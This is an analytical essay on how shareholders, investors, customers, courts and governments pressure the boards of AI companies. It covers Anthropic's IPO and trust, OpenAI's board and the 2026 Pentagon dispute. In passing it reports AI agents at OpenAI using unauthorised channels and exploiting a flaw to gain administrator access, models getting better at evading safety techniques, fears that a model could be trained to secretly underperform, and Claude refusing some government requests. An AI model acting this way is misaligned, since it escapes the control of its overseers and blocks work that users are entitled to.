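Let f be the founders' share of the votes cast and s the support among everyone else. If the founders oppose a proposal, its total support is

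(1 − f) × s

If founders hold 50.1% of the votes and oppose a proposal that has 60% support among the rest, it receives 0.499 × 0.6, or about 29.9%, of the total. The board can then report that about 70% of votes opposed a resolution that most outside investors wanted. Even if every other shareholder votes in favour, the proposal gets 49.9% and fails.

Excluding founders' votes from the results gives a rough idea of what outside shareholders think. Founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. A 2026 proposal to give every Meta share one vote received 26.5% of the vote. Outsiders held at most 39.2% of the votes, so if Mark Zuckerberg voted against the proposal, at least 67% of the votes they cast were in favour.

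At Alphabet the same request received 31.1%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, estimates that support was 96% excluding Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. That estimate assumes that every Class B holder voted against, but some of them are not founders. Excluding only the votes of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, lowers the figure to about 79%. Either way, a large majority of outside shareholders wanted to end the arrangement that made their votes ineffective.

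### Proposals about AI in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the main AI-related votes at three companies. The Alphabet estimates leave out all Class B shares, so they are probably a little high, while the Meta figures are minimums.

| Company | What shareholders requested | Total support, 2026 | Support outside founder control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% (12.3% in 2025) | About 38% |
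| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | About 29% |
| Alphabet | More disclosure on climate goals, given data centres' power use | 7.3% (8.2% in 2025) | About 23% |
| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the audit committee | 3.7% | About 12% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | About 5% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% (9.9% in 2025) | At least 26% |
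| Meta | Report on climate goals | 6.9% | At least 17% |
| Amazon | Report on whether AI and data centres threaten its climate goals | 18.4% (20.1% in 2025) | No founder control |
| Amazon | Council to advise on AI's effects on workers | 0.001% | No founder control |

The data proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. It asked the companies to assess the risks of using other people's data unethically or improperly, including risks to "public welfare", according to *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI. In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders also rejected requests for reports on AI's risks to free speech and human rights, as Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported. A proposal that year about discrimination by generative AI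 received only 0.46% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*. Almost no outside shareholders can have supported it, so founder control cannot explain a result that low.

Microsoft is a useful comparison because no founder controls the vote. The same group's data proposal received about 36% of the vote there in December 2024, close to the estimate for Alphabet's outside shareholders, so the request seems to have had similar support among ordinary investors at both companies. The official result, however, was three times as high at Microsoft.

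Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Support for the data proposal barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so much of that year's decline probably came from new proposals that few investors supported, such as the plan for a workers' council at Amazon, rather than from waning concern about AI. Investors were more willing to vote for a report than for changes to how the board organises itself.

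Boards also gained more control over which shareholder proposals reach the ballot. A company that wanted to exclude one used to ask the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether they agreed. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. The SEC stopped reviewing most such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon challenged that year went to a vote.

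### Whether a board responds to a vote it has won

Boards of ordinary companies often act on nonbinding shareholder proposals that win a majority vote. In *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (2010), Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and Stephen Stubben studied governance proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. The share that boards carried out roughly doubled over the period. Directors who carried them out were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats, on the same board or at other companies. This fits the idea that directors respond because they can lose their jobs for ignoring shareholders, though better directors may simply be both more responsive and more secure.

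Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Gine and Maria Guadalupe came closer to showing cause in *The Vote Is Cast* (2012) by comparing governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Whether a proposal gets 51% or 49% of the vote is close to chance, so the two groups of companies should otherwise have been alike. Share prices rose after proposals narrowly passed, which suggests that investors expected the result to change something.

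A weak result for a director can matter too. In *Electing Directors*, Jie Cai, Jacqueline Garner and Ralph Walkling (2009) found that boards whose directors received fewer votes were later more likely to replace the chief executive, and tended to cut excess CEO pay. At Alphabet in 2026, John Hennessy, who chairs both the board and its governance committee, won 85% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that he would have had about 54% without Class B shares. At a company without founder control, a chairman that close to losing would probably have contacted the largest shareholders about their concerns.

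These studies give little reason to expect AI proposals to succeed. None of the proposals in the table came near a majority, and at Alphabet and Meta none could have reached one if the founders opposed it. Alphabet's board has kept opposing equal votes for all shares even though support has exceeded 30% two years running. A losing vote is more likely to change a company's reporting than its plans, but directors can still learn from it which complaints are widely shared, and journalists and other investors can quote the level of support.

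Founder control can even keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. Under SEC rules, a company can exclude a proposal if shareholders have recently voted on much the same subject twice and the latest vote gave it less than 15%. Class B shares made up about 68% of the votes cast at Alphabet in 2026, so if all Class B holders oppose a proposal, it needs about 46% support from everyone else to reach 15%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the data proposal to return in 2027, but the company could probably exclude it because it has twice received only about 12%.

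Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and a lawsuit is a better explanation for it than the shareholder proposal that the same analysis credits. The proposal asked the company to make its audit committee responsible for AI, and the board pointed to the new committee in its answer, before the vote. The lawsuit was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Pension funds had accused Alphabet's leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties. In a settlement filed in spring 2025, Alphabet agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Shareholders with no chance of winning a vote thus changed how the board was organised, though over antitrust rather than AI.

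Microsoft made a more substantial change while a proposal was pending. In 2025 shareholders asked for a report on how well it detects customers who misuse its AI and cloud products to violate human rights. Shareholders rejected the proposal in December, but Microsoft had already cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft publicly thanked the newspaper, so the article is a much more likely cause than the proposal.

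### Conditions attached to funding

Investors in a private company rarely file shareholder proposals, because they can negotiate terms before they invest. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank's later investment came with a similar deadline, which gave the attorneys general a lot of leverage over OpenAI in 2025.

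A condition like this changes the board's choice long before the deadline. When OpenAI's directors approved the 2024 funding, they could still have refused the money and raised less elsewhere. Afterwards, keeping the old structure meant risking billions of dollars that the company had probably already begun to spend. Under the earlier rule, the condition lowered p, the chance that the company would survive if the board held firm, without any investor having to make a threat. The directors share responsibility for this, since they agreed to the terms while two state officials could still oppose the restructuring.

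Investors can also bargain for a say in a decision that once belonged to the board. Under an earlier contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board decided when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, and that decision would have ended Microsoft's rights to newer technology. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The change protected Microsoft from a board that might declare success early to escape the contract. It also meant that a charity's directors could no longer decide alone on a question close to the centre of its mission.

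### Anthropic's founders and their one share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The IPO raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each, and issuing more of them does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects a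 majority of the directors.

The founders' voting power is greater than 50.1% because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. If they vote those shares the same way, a proposal with 60% support among other shareholders would get at most about 27% of the total vote, rather than 29.9%. That advantage should shrink, because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

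Anthropic differs from Meta and Alphabet because most of its founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes follow the split among Class A shares, and 60% support among those shares would then be enough to win. With seven founders voting yes or no, one side will normally have at least four, so a deadlock would require someone to abstain or leave. The share lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

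Investors increasingly accept terms like these. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several share classes also outperformed similar companies by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This does not show that founder control improves performance, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

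### What Anthropic tells investors about its mission

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states the company's duty to balance profit against its mission. The company also warns that its structure may make it hard for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the filing's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

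Such candour also protects the company, because an investor who later sues over the cost of a safety decision will struggle to claim there was no warning. But warning about a risk does not commit the company to act on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" so as to sound like a normal company. He also concluded that it would not slow down unless its competitors did too. A month later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, on its own. The delay is evidence against his conclusion, though six weeks is a fairly small test.

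Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that the public benefit requirement could lead some investors to value the shares less. The size of the offering suggests that most investors did not mind much. Nobody knows what they would have paid for an ordinary company with the same products, so the shares may still have sold at a discount.

### The pressures a listing adds

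Investors' reactions to a listed company's decisions show in its share price within minutes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days after its stock market debut, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The rise suggests that investors did not punish the board for its caution.

The rise may have had other causes. There were rumours over the weekend, which some experts doubted, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Dario Amodei's announcement also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Investors may even have seen the delay as a cheap way to avoid a much more expensive accident. They would probably react very differently to a year's delay or the withdrawal of a popular product, and a board used to rising share prices might find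 that reaction harder to ignore.

Anthropic's directors can withstand a brief fall in the company's share price. The founders cannot lose a general vote, and the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz. Long-term contracts restrict the board more than the stock market does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic is growing quickly and the payments are spread over two decades, but if the board stopped the sale of new models for long, the company would still have to pay for the computers unless the contracts let it cancel.

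Disclosure rules give outsiders facts that a private company could have kept to itself. On 2 November Anthropic updated its prospectus to report a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It also warned there that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors needed to know this because it could affect the business, but it was just as useful to regulators, staff and campaigners. Listed companies must publish financial results every quarter, so Anthropic's board will face questions about spending and growth far more often than before.

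Investors can also sue a company that misleads them. Under federal law, people who bought shares in an IPO can claim their losses if the registration document contained an important false statement, without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The directors are personally liable too, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. Insurance normally covers most of the cost, but the rule gives even a part-time director a reason to check what managers say about safety. It may also encourage lawyers to make the company's promises vaguer, since vague promises are hard to prove false.

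A listing also greatly reduces the stake needed to sue over Anthropic's mission. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance a public benefit corporation's interests, and they normally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. For a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. A 2% stake in Anthropic would cost billions of dollars, so before the listing hardly anyone outside the company could have brought such a case. Now a wealthy campaigner could quickly buy enough shares to sue, but generally couldn't challenge decisions made before the purchase. The case would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could have approved.

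### OpenAI's two bank chief executives

OpenAI may follow Anthropic onto the stock market as soon as 2027. On 21 July 2026 it appointed two directors to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the business: David Vélez, who founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign yet from its boardroom that a listing was coming.

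A company in OpenAI's position has good reasons to want directors like these. A listed company needs an audit committee of independent directors who can read its accounts, and OpenAI's long-term commitments make its accounts unusually hard to judge. Vince runs a closely regulated bank, so he should know what serious risk controls look like. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the two men's experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses. Financial expertise could also make the board more independent, since directors who understand the company's finances are harder to frighten with claims that it will run out of money.

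The appointments could also tilt the board towards investors. Olson saw such a tilt in April, before Vélez and Vince joined. Bank chief executives spend much of their working lives with investors and depend on their good opinion, so they can share shareholders' view of what a sensible company does without being told to.

The two bankers' expertise explains their seats on the business's board better than their seats on the Foundation's. A charity that controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars needs some financial skill, but its main task is to judge whether the business is serving the mission. OpenAI could have put both men on the business's board alone, which would have kept more of the Foundation's directors separate from the business. Instead they vote on both boards, while Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined in September, votes only on the Foundation's. That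 arrangement is better evidence of a tilt than their banking careers, though it does not show how either man votes.

The Foundation's 26% stake helps protect the business's directors from removal by other shareholders, but a listing could dilute it. If new shares cut the stake to 20%, removing a director would take the votes of about 83% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold, down from about 90%. That is still a large majority, and the Foundation could appoint the replacements, but OpenAI's directors have less protection from dilution than Anthropic's founders gave themselves.

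## Customers and government, and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

Customers, like shareholders, can press a company by taking their money elsewhere. Unlike other customers, a government can also punish a supplier that refuses its terms. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did both to Anthropic, but the company still refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, then revised the terms three days later after users and some of its staff reacted angrily.

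### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than Anthropic gave its commercial customers. The agencies could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which left little room for an exception.

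Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A supplier is well placed to judge how reliable its product is, but the surveillance argument is partly about what the law should forbid, which legislators normally decide. A company may still decline work it considers wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

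### The government's case

The government argued that the president and the defence secretary answer for military operations and must decide how to conduct them within the law. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a partial veto over those decisions. No commander would want to depend on a call to a supplier in an emergency. But according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

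Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Before the department imposed any sanctions, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had also refused some government users' requests more than once. Lin describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

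The government's most serious worry was about future models. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. But it trains each new version and could make one that secretly performs badly at tasks the company dislikes. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the government, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this kind of manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

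Anthropic answered that the department and its cloud suppliers test every new model before using it. The government conceded to Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Distrust is a good enough reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic.

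### The ultimatum and the money at stake

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

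Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the military and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

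The military contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which the company had said earlier that month was running at $14 billion a year. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, so even if the department had spent the full amount, it would have averaged less than 1% of revenue at that rate.

Hegseth's ban on contractors put far more money at risk. Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Reuters reported in early March that other investors were urging Anthropic's executives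 to calm the dispute.

Taken literally, the ban could have threatened Anthropic's survival, because Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power and also work for the military. Under the earlier rule for holding firm, that threat would have greatly lowered p, the chance that the company still functions. But the designation law did not give Hegseth the power to order such a ban, as Lin later ruled, so a board with good lawyers could have discounted the threat.

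### Who decided at Anthropic

Amodei spoke for Anthropic throughout and negotiated with Michael by email. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, joined Amodei at the meeting with Hegseth. Amodei is also a director, but no board vote on the refusal has become public, nor has any action by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Boards normally discuss a possible loss of billions of dollars, so the directors were probably at least consulted. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, had joined the board two weeks before the deadline, but it is unclear what he advised.

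The refusal in the Pentagon dispute shows that a company can resist outside pressure when its chief executive and co-founders want it to. It is weak evidence of how independent directors respond to such pressure, because they did not have to resist their own managers or staff. The company's status as a public benefit corporation would have given directors legal protection if investors had objected.

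In early March, The Information published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic staff that some of the messages from OpenAI and the department were "straight up lies". Amodei apologised for the memo's tone but kept both restrictions.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two separate laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company went to both Lin's court in California and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

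| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
| First ruling | Suspended the sanctions, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Largely for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |
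| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No | Yes |
| Did the evidence support a security risk? | No | Yes |

Lin relied heavily on what officials wrote at the time. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their sanctions. In it, he complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said "we are very close here". Federal agencies later sought to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. Officials who feared sabotage would have been unlikely to act this way.

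The D.C. Circuit's judges were more reluctant to question the military in wartime. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the department's access to AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" but questioned how much say a company should have over what its product may do, Courthouse News reported. In September Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

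The list of lawyers in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows that fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. Their support may have encouraged the company to keep fighting, but it did not persuade the majority of the judges.

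The two main rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, although they plainly conflict on the government's motives. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

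Meanwhile the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer it had written them for. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies and with companies that also work for the military. That business was always worth far more than the contract.

### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Late on 27 February, hours after the sanctions, he announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said it would still prevent its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would do this by citing existing laws and policies in the contract, running the models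 only in the cloud and keeping its own engineers involved.

Critics objected that Anthropic considered existing law itself inadequate. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a detailed picture of someone's life. Amodei wrote in the leaked memo that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk.

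On 2 March Altman announced new terms. The department agreed not to use OpenAI's systems intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the systems without a further change to the contract. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

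The clause on bought data was a real concession because it goes beyond what existing law clearly forbids. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and the changes Altman announced did not cover weapons. It is unclear whether OpenAI's board approved either version. One of its directors, Paul Nakasone, had run the NSA and could have explained how intelligence agencies read such clauses. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI treated the contract as a safety matter, which would make it subject to the stricter voting rule in the company's agreement with California.

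### Uninstalls, downloads and the boycott

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of about 9%. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that day. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% on 28 February, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

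These are estimates from an outside company, but they measure what people did. They do not show how many customers OpenAI lost. Uninstalls rose 295%, or almost quadrupled, but the total may still be small for an app with hundreds of millions of users. People who delete the app can also keep using the website or forget to cancel their subscription.

The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT gave a much larger figure, saying in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Their count included people who had shared the campaign on social media or signed up on its website, as well as those who had cancelled. OpenAI had just reported about 50 million paying subscribers, so it would have lost 3% of them if all 1.5 million had been subscribers and had cancelled. The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, and OpenAI has not published it.

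Anthropic said that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. The company can count its own subscribers, but some of that growth came before the dispute, including after its Super Bowl ads in early February. The boycott of OpenAI also began before the Pentagon agreement, in response to Greg Brockman's political donations and the immigration authorities' use of the company's technology. The one-day jump in uninstalls is therefore better evidence of a reaction to the agreement than Anthropic's subscriber growth or the total number of people boycotting OpenAI.

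### Why the public pushed the two companies in opposite directions

Surveillance and autonomous weapons are easy to understand, unlike most questions about AI safety. Anthropic's refusal also gave the public a decision to compare with OpenAI's. If OpenAI had signed the same contract when there was no dispute in the news, few users would have heard of it.

Users could also switch in minutes. Claude was a similar product at a similar price, so people angry with OpenAI lost little by leaving. OpenAI earned much of its revenue from individual subscribers, whereas Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, so a Pentagon supporter who wanted to punish Anthropic may never have been its customer. The customers who could seriously hurt Anthropic were military contractors, and they worried more about losing government work than about public opinion.

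Staff opinion also mattered. Hundreds of Google employees and, by the day of the deadline, more than 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the demands Anthropic had refused. The OpenAI signatories were only about 1% or 2% of its staff, whereas nearly all its staff had signed the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work for OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on 7 March, after the revision, and said the issues had deserved more deliberation. No similar revolt became public at Anthropic, where giving in would probably have been harder to explain to staff than refusing.

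Yielding to the public also carried very different risks for the two companies. It would have required no change from Anthropic, since the public mostly supported what it was already doing. OpenAI could satisfy some of its critics without losing the contract, because the department had just expelled one supplier and had reason to keep the next. If Hegseth had threatened OpenAI with the same sanctions for reopening the terms, OpenAI might never have revised them.

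Users, employees and journalists criticised OpenAI during the same three days, so it is impossible to separate their effects. The revision addressed their main complaint about surveillance, and Altman admitted that the first announcement had been a mistake. Outside pressure is therefore a convincing explanation for the change in terms, even though the financial damage was probably small. Altman may have feared a longer boycott or more resignations.

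### Congress and the White House after the July break-in

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians began examining how the company governs itself. By 10 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, had opened an investigation. In a letter to Altman, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unauthorised message boards. In late June the agents found a flaw that gave them administrator access to an internal system. He alleged that in early July OpenAI's leaders rebuilt the compromised server and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

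Hawley's allegation gives OpenAI's directors specific questions to ask, such as who approved the restart and whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee beforehand. A Senate investigation can also uncover documents that managers have not shown the board, although senators cannot dismiss an executive or change a company's committees.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions, many of them about the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports that they also complained about OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter, which had left out employees' warnings about poor monitoring. The signatories were in the minority party and could not issue subpoenas,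 so Altman could ignore them at little legal risk. It is unclear whether he met their 13 November deadline.

OpenAI said the same day that its new monitoring system had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face attack. This is encouraging, but a replay of a known attack is an easier test than a new one. An independent overseer could check OpenAI's claim.

The White House asked for changes inside the companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

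The accord has no legal force, but a company that refused to sign would have had to consider what happened to Anthropic in February. No evidence has emerged that officials threatened any company over the accord, and companies that already had safety teams and outside assessors gave up little by signing. The accord's effect on boards will depend heavily on whom the auditors report to. American law requires the financial auditors of listed companies to answer to a committee of independent directors, because managers might otherwise hide bad news or replace an auditor who finds it. If safety auditors reported only to the chief executive, directors would depend on managers as much as before.

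## Safeguards meant to help directors hold firm

Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a structure to help directors resist pressure. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. Neither structure has been publicly tested by pressure like that of November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and investors got Sam Altman reinstated, so the best available way to judge them is to ask what each would have changed then.

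### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that most of its directors would not depend on investors for their seats. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. As Anthropic's outside lawyers, they helped draft the trust, so they know its terms well but are hardly neutral. The trust holds a special class of shares that have almost no financial value but let its trustees elect and remove directors. At first it could fill one of five seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it has had the right to fill four of seven since February 2026.

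Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. Before they appoint anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

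In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' main job is to pick directors, which doesn't require technical skill, but they would need someone they trust to tell them whether a safety complaint is serious.

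When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. They can still have something to gain from the company, such as a future job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee, but requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would remove the doubt in future cases. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer interviewed by Stokel-Walker, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

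### The seat that decides the majority

Under Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company and request information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. It would probably have to do so through the directors it elects.

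Those directors can outvote the others only if the trust has filled all four of its seats, and it had not done so for most of 2026. According to loops, the trust's directors in early October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's directors had apparently held a majority for only weeks.

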